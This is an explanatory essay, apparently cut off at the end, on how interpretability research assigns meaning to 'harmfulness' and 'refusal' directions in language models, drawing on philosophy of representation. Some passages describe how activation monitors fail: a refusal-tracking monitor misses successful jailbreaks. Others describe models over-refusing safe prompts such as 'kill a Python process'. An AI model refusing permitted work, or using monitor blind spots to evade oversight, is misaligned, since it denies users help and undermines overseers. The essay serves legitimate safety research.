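# What internal representations of harm in AI models mean: how interpretability research assigns them content and tests it

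## Patterns inside language models that track harm, and the question of what they mean

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained neural network between its input and its output. Researchers have found patterns in the internal states of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, that differ reliably between harmful and harmless text. They have named these patterns "harmfulness", "toxicity", "deception" and "refusal", among other things. Calling a pattern "harmfulness", for example, implies that it represents harm and not something that usually accompanies harm.

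*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a typical case. The researchers gave chat models harmful requests, such as one for instructions to make a bomb, and harmless ones, such as how to make a cake, and recorded the models' internal states. The states fell into two clusters, and the researchers called the line from the centre of the harmless cluster to the centre of the harmful one the harmfulness direction. But the line could reflect any of several differences between the requests. A request for a bomb contains a word that seldom appears in innocent requests, it breaks the provider's rules, most people would think it wrong to help with it, and a chat model will normally decline it. In their conference slides, Zhao and colleagues ask of the clusters "what is encoded here?" and offer harmfulness, refusal or a mix of the two as possible answers.

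### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, often several thousand, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, describe each layer as a pair of blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward block then works on each token separately. Neither block overwrites the list it receives. Each adds its own output to it:

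new list = old list + attention output + feed-forward output

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. An activation is the list of numbers the model computes at one layer for one token. The model converts the last layer's activation into probabilities for the next token.

At each word, these models can use only that word and the ones before it. The activation at the second word of a request therefore cannot reflect the tenth, but the activation at the last word can carry information about the whole request. Chat software also adds a few marker tokens after the user's last word to show that the request is over and the answer should begin. Researchers have to choose which token's activation to study, and the choice affects what they find. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues took a harmfulness direction from the last token of the user's instruction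 and a refusal direction from the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers.

### Directions and projections

A direction is a fixed vector in the space of activations: one list of numbers, of the same length as an activation, that stays the same whatever the input. The commonest way to find one is to average and subtract:

d = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

Here mean(harmful) is the average activation over a set of harmful requests, at a chosen layer and token, and mean(harmless) is the same average over harmless requests. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) used 100 requests of each kind and divided d by its length, so that only its direction mattered. A new request's score is the projection of its activation onto this vector, calculated by multiplying the two number by number and adding the products. The score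 measures how strongly the pattern is present.

An invented example with two numbers per activation shows the arithmetic. If the harmful mean is (4, 3) and the harmless mean is (1, −1), then d is (3, 4). Its length is 5, so the scaled direction is (0.6, 0.8). The harmful mean projects to 4.8 and the harmless mean to −0.2, so the midpoint is 2.3. A new request with activation (2, 1) projects to 2.0, which is slightly on the harmless side of the midpoint.

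The subtraction works on any two sets of text. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) applies it to a model's own answers, sorted by how harmful a judge rated them, and calls the result a "harmful behavior direction". Applying it to requests that a model refuses and requests that it answers gives a refusal direction, whose strength researchers understand as controlling whether the model declines. Each direction is named after the labels used to sort the text, but the vector also includes any other average difference between the two sets. Llorente-Saguer therefore stripped the final punctuation from every prompt. The harmful prompts in one standard dataset all end in a full stop and most prompts in the usual harmless dataset do not, so a classifier using only the final punctuation would separate the two almost perfectly.

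### Other tools for reading and changing activations

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes reading directions, which measure what information is present, from intervention directions, which researchers use to change the model's state. The field's other tools fall into the same two groups.

A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict a label, such as "harmful", from activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear version that multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds the results and averages the sum over the tokens. The weights also form a direction, but they are trained to minimise errors on the labelled examples, whereas the subtraction takes the difference between two averages.

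A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large set. Each vector in the set is called an SAE feature. According to Zhang and colleagues, the set usually has 16 to 128 times as many vectors as the activation has entries. The autoencoder isn't trained on labels for harm, so a label like "violence" has to be added afterwards. Usually a language model writes the label after reading passages on which the feature is active. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes this procedure, and its title suggests one way a label can be wrong, which is that a feature labelled "coffee" may also activate on "coffins".

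Three other methods change the model's state. In steering, the researcher adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs and observes how the output changes. In ablation, the researcher removes a component, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average value, to see whether the output depended on it. In patching, also known as interchange intervention, the researcher runs the model on both the bomb request and the cake request, copies part of an activation from one run into the other, and measures how much the answer changes.

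### Vehicle and content

A researcher who has computed d for a model knows its exact values but may not know what it means. Philosophers of mind distinguish the vehicle, which is the internal state that does the representing, from the content, which is what it represents. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. In a language model, the vehicle might be a direction or an SAE feature, and its content might be "this request is harmful".

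*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that the field's favourite word, "feature", is used both for parts of a network and for the things those parts represent. Iwan Williams had collected examples in an earlier essay, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* A well-known 2020 article by Olah and colleagues on image-recognition networks says that "Features are connected by weights", which can only be true of parts of the network. The same article describes neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", which are parts of dogs. Some researchers have tried to separate the two meanings. The glossary of *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) reserves the word "latent" for the autoencoder's unit, though its definition, "a learned feature of the SAE rather than a feature of the data", still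 uses "feature" in both senses.

The claim "this model has a harmfulness feature" is ambiguous in a way that can be seriously misleading. It can mean that the network contains a component that somebody has labeled "harmfulness". This is easy to establish, since subtracting one set of activations from another always yields a vector. It can also mean that some requests are harmful and that the model detects this, which requires a different kind of evidence. The word "representation" is similarly ambiguous. In machine learning it often refers to any intermediate pattern of activation. Williams and colleagues reserve it for components whose function is to carry information about something outside the system and so to guide what the system does. Under this stricter usage, the state must carry the information, the model must use it, and it must be possible for the state to be wrong.

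The distinction also separates two research questions. One is about vehicles, including the layer and token where a representation is found and whether it consists of one direction or several. The other is about content, which Williams and colleagues illustrate with an old philosophical puzzle about what makes an internal state represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things.

### The candidate contents

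A direction that separates harmful from harmless requests has at least six possible interpretations. The table pairs each one with a prompt for which its prediction differs from a rival's.

| Candidate content | Prompt that tells it apart | Expected projection |
|---|---|---|
| Harm-related words | "How do I kill a Python process?" | High if the direction tracks words, low if it tracks harmfulness |
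| Phrasing typical of harmful prompts | "How to make a bread" | High for phrasing, low for words and for harmfulness |
| Harmfulness | "My grandmother lets me use her bank card. Suggest reasons for withdrawals that she won't question." | High for harmfulness, low for words and for phrasing |
| What policy forbids | "Release this worm inside our sealed test network", under a policy that bans all use of worms | High for policy, low for harmfulness |
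| Moral wrongness | "I promised my dying father I would never sell his watch. Write the advert." | High for wrongness, low for policy and for harmfulness |
| Coming refusal | "How do I kill someone in Call of Duty?", put to a model that declines it | High for refusal, low for harmfulness |

The bomb request and the cake request differ on all of these readings except phrasing, so comparing them can't show which of the other five is right. Phrasing is also a possible reading because researchers rarely use matched pairs. They average over large collections that different people wrote for different purposes, and the harmful collection has its own style.

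The Python prompt comes from *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), which contains 250 safe prompts that share vocabulary with unsafe ones and 200 unsafe contrasts made by minimal edits, such as changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". The safe prompts come in ten types. Some use a word with an innocent second meaning (a can of coke) or a figure of speech (killing time at the airport). Some apply a violent verb to a harmless target such as weeds, or set the violence in a video game. Others are requests for definitions or questions about history. Röttger and colleagues used the prompts to study which safe requests a model wrongly refuses, and they attributed the refusals to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to particular words. The same prompts work equally well for testing a direction.

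The bread prompt comes from *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which used a language model to replace the dangerous part of harmful prompts with something innocent while keeping the sentence structure. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread" (the grammar is in the original). A detector that still flags the new prompt as harmful is responding to the sentence structure.

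The difference between violating a policy and causing harm is harder to see when developers write their policies with harm in mind. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor that reads a model's activations and outputs what they call a harm score. The training labels came from a language model that answered a fixed series of questions drawn from the company's cyber policy, so the monitor learned to predict classifications under that policy. When Alfano and colleagues constructed their scenarios, they counted some techniques, such as worm deployment, as harmful in all cases, and others, such as network scanning, as harmful only when the purpose is offensive. Counting all worm deployment as harmful includes a defender's experiment on a sealed network, which puts nobody at risk.

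Many moral wrongs, such as broken promises and petty ingratitude, endanger no one and appear in no usage policy. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) uses the same subtraction to build three separate directions, which distinguish moral from neutral text, approving from disapproving verdicts, and refused from answered requests, and then compares them.

The hardest alternative to rule out is that a direction tracks whether the model is about to refuse, since developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. The useful test prompts are those the model gets wrong, either harmless requests that it refuses or harmful ones that it accepts. These prompts differ between models, which limits what any single row of the table can settle. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) quotes a version of Llama-2-7B refusing the Python question, saying that it could not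 assist with "illegal or harmful activities". A high projection for that prompt in that model would be consistent with a direction that tracks words or one that tracks coming refusal. It would also be consistent with a direction that tracks harmfulness but is wrong about this prompt, a possibility that Zhao and colleagues raise about their own clusters. Separating the three takes further prompts, including some that contain the alarming word but that the model still answers.

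### What hangs on the answer

Google DeepMind already uses probes of this kind in public versions of Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues call this domain particularly difficult because harmful prompts closely resemble ordinary questions from people who defend computer systems. Attackers and defenders use the same vocabulary, so a monitor that tracks harm-related words will stop a defender who asks how a piece of malware works. It will also let through the polite message about the grandmother's bank card. A monitor that tracks harmfulness should get both right, but it will fail where the harm does not show in the request, for example when a user splits a dangerous task into innocent-looking steps.

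A monitor that tracks whether the model is about to refuse has a worse defect, because it misses successful jailbreaks. Jailbreaks are prompts written to get a model to comply with something it would normally decline. When one succeeds, the model isn't about to refuse, so the monitor raises no alarm in the case it was installed to catch. A monitor that tracks policy works until the policy changes. All four monitors could score nearly the same on a test set that mixes blatant attacks with everyday requests.

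The choice of repair also depends on what the direction represents. Llorente-Saguer points out that a model which recognises harm but fails to refuse needs a different remedy from one which does not recognise the harm, and that the two failures look identical in the models' outputs. Researchers can use activations to tell them apart only if the direction under study tracks harmfulness. If it tracks alarming words, a high projection on a request the model answered shows only that the request contained such words.

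## When an internal state counts as representing harm

Researchers can easily compute a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests, so they need a further standard before calling it a representation of harm. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns three conditions widely accepted by philosophers of cognitive science into tests for language models.

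The tests are relative to a task, which Harding defines as a set of inputs together with a measure of how good each output is. Suppose the task is to answer the question "Could this cause harm?" about many different requests. The model's earlier layers turn each request into an activation, and its later layers turn the activation into an answer. The activations represent harmfulness if they meet these conditions:

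- Information: the activations carry information about whether the requests are harmful.
- Use: the model uses that information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent whether its request is harmful.

Harding describes the conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation and does not claim that they are strictly necessary or sufficient.

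### Information

Harding measures information by how far the activation reduces uncertainty about the property:

information = uncertainty about the label − uncertainty about the label given the activation

If half of the requests are harmful, the uncertainty about whether a given request is harmful starts at one bit. A probe's average loss on new requests, also in bits, is an upper limit on the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. A loss of 0.2 bits therefore shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about harmfulness. The requests have to be new because a probe can memorise the ones it was trained on.

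A direction that tracks only words can also pass this test, but only if alarming words are more common in the harmful requests than in the harmless ones. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a more general limit of probing. Probing relies on a correlation between the activation and something upstream, which can exist even if nothing downstream depends on the activation.

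### Use

To show that a model uses information about harm, a researcher removes that information from an activation, leaves everything else as it was, and checks whether the output gets worse. Harding counts the information as removed only if every plausible probe for harm becomes less certain. A probe is plausible if it might read the activation the way the later layers do, and Harding suggests keeping these probes small and, in most cases, linear. Probes for all other properties must still give nearly the same predictions as before, showing that the rest of the activation is intact.

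The output must also get worse "in an expected way". In Harding's example, a model continuing "the man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If it loses the information that the subject is singular, both probabilities should move towards 50%. A shift to 99% for "was" and 1% for "were" might also lower the model's score, but it would not show that the model had been using information about singular and plural.

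If an intervention removes only a model's information about harm, the model should become unsure whether bombs are more harmful than cakes, but it should still be able to summarise requests about either. If it starts answering "yes" to every question or writing broken sentences, the intervention has damaged something else. A change in refusals is weak evidence on its own that a direction in the model's activations represents harm, because changing a direction that carried only the decision to decline would have the same effect. It helps to check refusals unrelated to harm, such as when the model declines to give next week's lottery numbers. If the direction represents harm, changing it should leave those refusals as they were.

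### Why erasure can remove the wrong property

Harding criticises iterative null space projection, a well-known erasure method, because it may remove other properties along with the one it targets. The researcher trains a linear probe for a property, deletes the part of every activation that the probe reads, and repeats this with a new probe on what remains until no linear probe can find the property.

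The invented two-number activations from before show how. The average harmful request was at (4, 3), the average harmless one at (1, −1), and the harmfulness direction was (0.6, 0.8). Suppose that the first number in each activation tracks alarming words. A word probe then reads 4 for the harmful average and 1 for the harmless one. Deleting the harmfulness direction means subtracting each activation's projection on it, multiplied by the direction:

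(4, 3) − 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.12, −0.84)

(1, −1) − (−0.2) × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.12, −0.84)

The word probe now reads 1.12 for both. If the model then does worse, it may have been relying on harmfulness or on alarming words, and the experiment can't show which. Williams and colleagues describe this problem as a failure to distinguish the hypothesised content from a confounding one.

This kind of overlap occurs whenever two directions are not at right angles. It is hard to avoid because a model that tracks more properties than its activations have dimensions cannot keep all their directions at right angles. Harding adds that the method makes the linear probes as uncertain as possible when a modest increase in uncertainty would do, yet a non-linear probe can sometimes still recover the property. Harding still accepts the results as coarse evidence of use.

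A more careful intervention would change the activation in small steps until the harm probes became uncertain, with a penalty for any change in what the probes for words, phrasing or refusal predict. Harding proposes this method and says it may be new. Researchers can also restrict the test to requests that have one property without the other, like the safe prompts in *XSTest*. Sometimes neither approach will work, because two properties occurred together so consistently in training that no intervention changes one without the other. Harding thinks that in some such cases there may be no fact about which of the two the activations represent.

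### Misrepresentation

An activation misrepresents a request when activations of its kind carry information about harm, but this one leads later layers to process the request as if it had a different label. By contrast, if a model has no representation of harm, its activations carry no information about harm on any request. According to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), the philosopher Dretske defined information so that a state can carry only true information. If representing were just a matter of carrying information in this sense, error would be impossible. Harding's statistical measure allows error, because a direction can carry 0.8 bits of information about harm and still misclassify some requests.

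Harding tests for misrepresentation by correcting the suspect activation and checking whether the model's error disappears. Suppose a model wrongly answers that "How do I kill a Python process?" could cause harm, and the request's activation has a high projection on the supposed harmfulness direction. The researcher alters the activation until the harm probes classify the request as harmless, while keeping the outputs of the probes for words and for upcoming refusal the same. If the model now answers correctly, the original activation misrepresented the request. If the answer is still wrong, this intervention gives no evidence that the activation caused the error.

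If a probe scores the message about the grandmother's bank card as harmless while the model answers that it could cause harm, the error is in the probe rather than in the model's representation. Patching in the activation from another prompt is a poor way to correct a misrepresentation, because the researcher would already have to know that the model represents the other prompt correctly and that the two activations represent every other property the same way. A system can misrepresent something without being able to notice the error. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (Wu, 2026) makes this point about representations in general, and in Harding's test the researcher supplies the correction.

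Whether an internal state is mistaken depends on how the task is graded. A state that marks the request for a worm on a sealed network as forbidden is correct if requests are graded by the policy against worms, but mistaken if they are graded by actual danger.

### Yetman's objections

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, offers a similar account. A state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Behaviour is robust if it survives small changes in the circumstances. Unlike the previous account, this one does not refer to a task and has no misrepresentation condition. Yetman holds that the four conditions are jointly sufficient but does not say whether they are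 necessary.

The objection to defining representations by tasks is that each representation then explains too little. A map of Toronto explains how its owner gets from any point in the city to any other, and it would be odd to credit the owner with a separate representation for each trip. The objection is a good one, and it applies to harm. If a model represents harm, the same state should matter when it declines a request, warns a user about mixing cleaning products, or picks the safer of two plans. A state that matters only when the model declines would be better described as representing a coming refusal. But without a task, somebody has to decide which behaviour is related to harm. Declining to explain how to build a bomb is related to harm, but also to policy and to alarming words, so calling it "harm-related behaviour" means assuming part of the answer. Testing a direction on several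 tasks, each with its own grading, would avoid this assumption and keep most of the generality of Yetman's account. The two accounts are also closer than they first appear, since Yetman accepts that judgements of robustness depend on the task and the environment.

Yetman also objects to Harding's claim that correct representation helps explain why a system succeeds and misrepresentation helps explain why it fails. Yetman argues that the same map can lead to either result, depending on how it is used. A driver who always holds the compass the wrong way round will reliably get lost with a perfect map, while one who keeps to the highways will do well with a map that is wrong about everything else.

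These examples count against Harding's test more than against the condition itself. The condition requires only that a state can be wrong, and the map is wrong about the side streets whether or not anyone drives on them. The test would miss this error because correcting the side streets would not help the highway driver. It could likewise miss a language model's error if the model misjudged the harm in a request but declined it anyway under an unrelated rule. Harding partly allows for such cases by saying that misrepresentation usually, but not always, makes performance worse.

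Researchers can probably do without the misrepresentation condition when asking Yetman's main question, which is whether language models use representations at all or merely look up memorised responses. The condition is much harder to drop when the question is whether a state represents harm or harm-related words. Yetman accepts that a state which tracks a correlate of a feature still carries information about the feature indirectly. By that standard, a state that detects harm-related words carries information about harm. The robustness condition would exclude this state only if researchers tested requests with misleading wording. They would then have to say whether the state had misrepresented harm or correctly represented words, which is the issue the misrepresentation condition was meant to capture.

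### Causal abstraction

Harding's tests take one property at a time. A related method, causal abstraction, tests a hypothesis about how several variables work together. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define a causal model as a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. A neural network is a causal model with a very large number of variables. A hypothesis such as "it judges the harm and then decides whether to refuse" is a causal model with only a few. The hypothesis is an abstraction of the network if

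τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω can translate. The symbols have the following meanings:

- L is the low-level model, here the network, and H is the high-level model, here the hypothesis.
- i is an intervention on the network, such as fixing the projection on a direction at a certain value. L_i is the network with that change made.
- Run computes the values of all the variables in a model, from the input to the output.
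- τ (tau) translates a state of the network into values of the high-level variables. It might, for example, count a projection above the earlier midpoint of 2.3 as "harmful".
- ω (omega) translates the intervention on the network into one on the hypothesis, such as "set harm to 1". H_ω(i) is the hypothesis with that change made.

The equation compares two results. A researcher gets the first by changing the network, running it and translating the outcome into the terms of the hypothesis. They get the second by translating the change into those terms, making it in the hypothesis and running that. If the hypothesis is right, the two results agree.

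*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement alone does not show where in the network each variable is represented. To show that, researchers have to assign each high-level variable its own part of the network, which is often a set of directions instead of neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, for instance whether both pairs match. The natural algorithm compares the objects within each pair, then compares the two results. Researchers could not match these steps to groups of neurons, but they could match them to directions after rotating the space of activations.

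The same example shows how a state can get its content from its causal role. Suppose the second pair consists of two faces. The variable for that pair depends on the faces and affects the final answer, so its content is something like "these faces have the same expression". The part of the network that τ translates into this variable inherits that content. Geiger and colleagues assume that the inputs and outputs already mean something, which is a substantial assumption for harm. A state that drives a model's answers about harm inherits whatever the model's word "harm" means, which could be harm itself or only what people tend to call harmful.

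### Two models of harm and refusal

Consider a chat model that refuses harmful requests, complies with harmless ones, and answers "Could this cause harm?" correctly about both. Two hypotheses would explain this. In model A a single variable, alarm, drives both the refusal and the answer:

alarm = 1 if the request is harmful, otherwise 0

refuses = alarm

answers "yes" = alarm

In model B there are separate variables for harm and for declining:

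harm = 1 if the request is harmful, otherwise 0

refuses = decline

answers "yes" = harm

Model B needs one more rule to set the value of decline. In a linked version, decline = harm. In an unlinked version, the model computes decline from something else, such as phrases it learned to refuse. As long as those phrases appear in every harmful request and no harmless ones, all the hypotheses predict the same ordinary behaviour.

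Interventions distinguish them. Setting a variable replaces its rule with a fixed value and updates every variable that depends on it. In linked model B, setting harm to 1 on a harmless request also sets decline to 1, so the model refuses and answers "yes". Setting only decline to 1 leaves harm at 0, so the model refuses but answers "no". The other predictions follow in the same way.

| Hypothesis | Variable changed | Harmless request, variable set to 1 | Harmful request, variable set to 0 |
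|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | alarm | Refuses, answers "yes" | Complies, answers "no" |
| Model B, linked | harm | Refuses, answers "yes" | Complies, answers "no" |
| Model B, linked | decline | Refuses, answers "no" | Complies, answers "yes" |
| Model B, linked | harm, with decline held at its old value | Complies, answers "yes" | Refuses, answers "no" |
| Model B, unlinked | harm | Complies, answers "yes" | Refuses, answers "no" |
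| Model B, unlinked | decline | Refuses, answers "no" | Complies, answers "yes" |

The top two rows are identical, so a direction that changes both the refusal and the answer is not evidence for model A over linked model B. To distinguish the two models, researchers have to find a direction that changes one output without the other, which model A does not allow. Zhao and colleagues ran steering experiments with this aim.

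To apply the equation to the earlier numbers, a researcher takes the cake request and sets its projection on the supposed harmfulness direction to 4.8, the value for the average harmful request. The researcher makes this change in two runs, one with the request alone and one with the question about harm added. Suppose the network refuses the request but answers "no" to the question. If τ translates the direction as alarm, the network's state translates to alarm = 1, refuses = 1, answers "yes" = 0. Setting alarm to 1 in Model A gives 1 for all three variables, so the equation fails.

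If τ translates the direction as decline instead, model B predicts harm = 0, decline = 1, refuses = 1, answers "yes" = 0. This prediction fits the run, provided that the researcher can also find a part of the network that corresponds to harm and stays at 0 throughout. The direction would then have the content of decline, which would make it a refusal direction regardless of what the researcher had called it.

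Real results are harder to interpret than the table suggests. If an answer stays the same after an intervention, the direction may still contribute to it. Yetman compares such cases to a house set on fire by burning grease and lightning at the same time, where preventing only one of the fires would not have saved the house. A language model may likewise compute the answer about harm in two places. A changed answer can also mislead, because the intervention may just make the model more likely to write "yes". Asking "Is this request safe?" as well would reveal that.

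Few networks will match any simple hypothesis perfectly. A network might behave like model A on every request except the Python question, which it treats as harmful. Strictly, this network fits a different model better, one whose variable means "harmful, or about killing a process". Under that model it has made no mistake, even though its treatment of the Python question looks like a misrepresentation. This is a version of the disjunction problem. Geiger and colleagues suggest that model A may still be the better explanation if it is simpler and predicts more, or if the larger system treats the odd case as an error and tends to correct it.

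### Mappings that permit too much

The result of a causal abstraction test also depends on which translations the researcher allows. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be mapped onto any algorithm if there is no limit on how complicated the translation can be. Models A and B could then both count as correct descriptions of the same network. The researchers also trained complicated translations on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. On the task of identifying the indirect object of a sentence, these translations predicted the effects of patching with 100% accuracy.

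The usual remedy is to allow only linear translations, such as rotations. Geiger and colleagues see some merit in this because later layers can easily use information stored linearly, and they knew of no pretrained large language model that stored a causal variable in any other way. But causal abstraction does not itself justify the assumption that networks store information linearly.

Linear translations can also produce false results. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Parasite Features* how a linear translation can join two unrelated directions in a network, one that distinguishes the inputs and one that controls the output, into what looks like a single causal variable. They found such false variables in language models on two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

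Suppose each of a model's activations has two numbers. The first is 3 for harmful requests and −3 for harmless ones, but no later layer uses it. The second is 1 if the request contains an alarming word and −1 if not, and the model refuses whenever this number is above zero. The message about the grandmother's bank card is harmful but polite, with no alarming words, so its activation is (3, −1) and the model complies. The model also complies with a cake request, whose activation is (−3, −1).

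A researcher tests the diagonal direction, which mixes the two numbers equally, by copying its value from the bank card run into the cake run. This raises both numbers by 3, giving (0, 2), and the model refuses to help with the cake. Information about harm appears to have caused the refusal, although the model never uses that information. Copying the first number alone would have had no effect.

The mistake is visible in the ordinary run here, because the model complies with the bank card message. If every harmful request in the test set had contained an alarming word, the model would have refused them all and the mistake would not have shown. Geiger and colleagues therefore put most weight on generalisation. A translation that reflects how the network works should predict the effects of interventions on inputs that were not used to find it. For example, one fitted to requests about weapons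 should also predict correctly for requests about financial abuse.

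## Whether the state is about harm, opinions about harm or words

Suppose a state inside a language model is active on poison recipes and on crime fiction that involves a poisoning. The state might mean "harmful" and be wrong about the fiction, or it might mean "harmful or fictional crime" and be right about both. Harding's misrepresentation condition requires that a state can be wrong, but it doesn't settle which cases are mistakes. The philosopher Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem, and it also arose in the earlier question about killing a Python process. Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that correlation alone cannot resolve it.

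What an engineer should do depends on which reading is right. If the state represents harm and fiction triggers it by mistake, the model needs better training. If the state represents "harmful or fictional crime", the model is working properly and the researcher has mislabeled the state.

### Why correlation favours the wider label

According to the simplest theories of content, a state represents whatever it carries information about. In an invented set of 100 requests, 50 are harmful, 10 are for crime fiction and 40 are ordinary. The state is active on all the harmful and fiction requests but none of the ordinary ones. By Harding's measure, it carries 0.61 bits of information about whether a request is harmful, but 0.97 bits about whether it is "harmful or crime fiction". No label can score higher than one that matches the state's activity exactly. A researcher who looks for the most informative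 label will therefore choose one that counts every mistake as a correct response.

*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue between the alignment researcher John Wentworth and the philosopher Steve Petersen, applies this problem to interpretability. Suppose an image model has a vector that means "horse", but an image of a cow at night also activates it, and the model then processes the image as if it showed a horse. A researcher who lists everything that activates the vector will find horses and a few cows, and may conclude that the vector has several meanings. A detector for horses and dark cows would produce the same list. Wentworth says that most interpretability methods are correlative in this way. Subtracting average activations certainly is, and so is labelling a feature from the passages that activate it. Steering and patching add evidence about what a state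 causes, but they do not show which of its triggers the state is about.

Fodor's own solution, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* dates to 1987, was to ask which of the state's responses depends on the other. Dark cows trigger the "horse" state only because horses do, so if horses stopped triggering it, dark cows would stop too, but horses would still trigger it if dark cows stopped. On this theory, the poison state means "harmful" if its response to fiction depends on its response to real recipes, and not the other way round. But if the state simply responds to the word "poison", both responses depend on the word, so by Fodor's test the word would be the content.

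### Errors that show in predictions

One reader of the dialogue replied that a state can be shown to be in error by the predictions it supports. If the "horse" state leads an observer to expect a horse when somebody switches on a light, and they see a cow, the observer was wrong. If the observer instead considers brown fur and black-and-white spots equally likely, "horse or cow at night" describes the state accurately. Wentworth was sympathetic to a similar comment.

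The same test could work for harm. A researcher could ask the model whether someone could use the finished crime story to poison a person. If the active state makes the model answer yes, but the story contains no usable method, the state has led to a false prediction. If the state only makes the model predict that the story will include a body and a detective, it hasn't led to an error. The test works well for states that inform many predictions. It is less useful for a state that only makes the model decline, because declining is not a prediction and can't be false.

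Another reader pointed out that the researcher's tool may cause the error. A sparse autoencoder feature for cats might respond to raccoons because of how the autoencoder was trained, even if the model's own cat detector does not. Later layers may also correct an early detector's mistakes.

### What training selected the state for

Teleosemantics, which Ruth Millikan did much to develop, starts from the idea that things with a function can malfunction. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped earlier animals survive and so explains why animals still have hearts. A heart that stops still has this function. Likewise, if evolution or learning selected a state because it carried information about something, the state represents that thing, and it misrepresents when it fails to carry that information.

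Nicholas Shea's version allows functions to come from learning as well as evolution, which makes it easier to apply to AI. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) illustrates it with a frog that snaps at small black flying things. The habit persisted because those things were usually flies, which fed the frog. Catching flies is therefore the frog's task, and a frog that swallows a black pellet has failed.

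If training strengthened the poison state because it helped the model turn down dangerous requests, then the state's content is "harmful" and its response to fiction is an error. This is clearest if training also rewarded the model for writing crime stories, since that would have worked against the response to fiction. If the training data contained no crime stories, nothing in training worked against that response. A commenter on the dialogue raised this difficulty about cows at night and suggested looking at future selection instead, so that a response is a mistake if later experience would remove it. But then what a state in a language model means now would depend on whether the developer later retrains the model, which is hard to accept. The frog example suggests a better answer. The frog's habit is for catching flies even if none of its ancestors ever met a pellet, because catching flies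 explains why the habit survived.

A second difficulty is that training rewards the output of the whole network, so individual parts may not have functions of their own. Another commenter imagined a network that recognises objects perfectly using enough neatly arranged components such as "horse or night cow or submarine or a back leg of a tarantula". A model could likewise recognise harmful requests reliably without any single state whose function is to detect harm. Measurements taken during training can show when a direction appears, but separate evidence is needed to show that it is useful to the model.

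Teleosemantics also implies that two identical models can differ in what their states represent. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) imagine a "Swamp LLM", an untrained model that by chance starts with exactly the weights of a trained one. They accept that its states would represent nothing, though even brief training would begin to give them functions. In *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, one participant objects to a similar verdict about hearts, arguing that a heart that appeared by chance would still pump, and that denying it has the function of pumping misses why people care about functions. If teleosemantics is right, researchers can't work out what a harmfulness direction means from the weights alone. They also need to know what the developers trained the model on.

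### Matching the structure of the world

Structural theories of content hold that internal states represent a set of things when the relations among the states mirror the relations among the things. Similarly, a street map represents a city partly because the distances between its marks match the distances between places. Williams cites an experiment by Abdou and colleagues, who found that models trained only on text produce similar activations for the names of similar colours. The equivalent for harm might be a projection that rises from petty theft through assault to murder. On this view, a projection that placed crime fiction next to real poison recipes would misrepresent the fiction but still represent harm.

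Williams points out that such matches are too common to establish representation by themselves. Distances among patterns in a frog's brain could by chance match distances among asteroids in another galaxy. The system must also exploit the match, which means that later processing responds to the relations among the states and that the system does better at its task when the match is closer.

The arrangement of a model's activations can also match the world as a by-product of matching word statistics, since people tend to use the names of similar colours in similar ways. To separate the two, Williams proposes adjusting the arrangement to fit either the real relations or the word statistics, and seeing which adjustment helps the model more. This requires cases where the two differ. Australia is probably one, because "Sydney" is likely to occur with the country's name more often than "Canberra"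 does. For harm, researchers could use sharks and mosquitoes, since sharks probably appear alongside words for danger more often but mosquitoes kill far more people.

In the closest existing experiment Williams found, Chen and colleagues (2023) pushed a model's activations for city names away from the values that matched the cities' real coordinates, and the model became much worse at identifying each city's country. Williams objects that the researchers didn't compare this with the effect of disturbing a match with word statistics. Williams also thinks it would have been fairer to score the answers by how probable they were in human writing than by whether they were factually correct, because the two models had only learned to predict text.

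### Functions that come from designers and users

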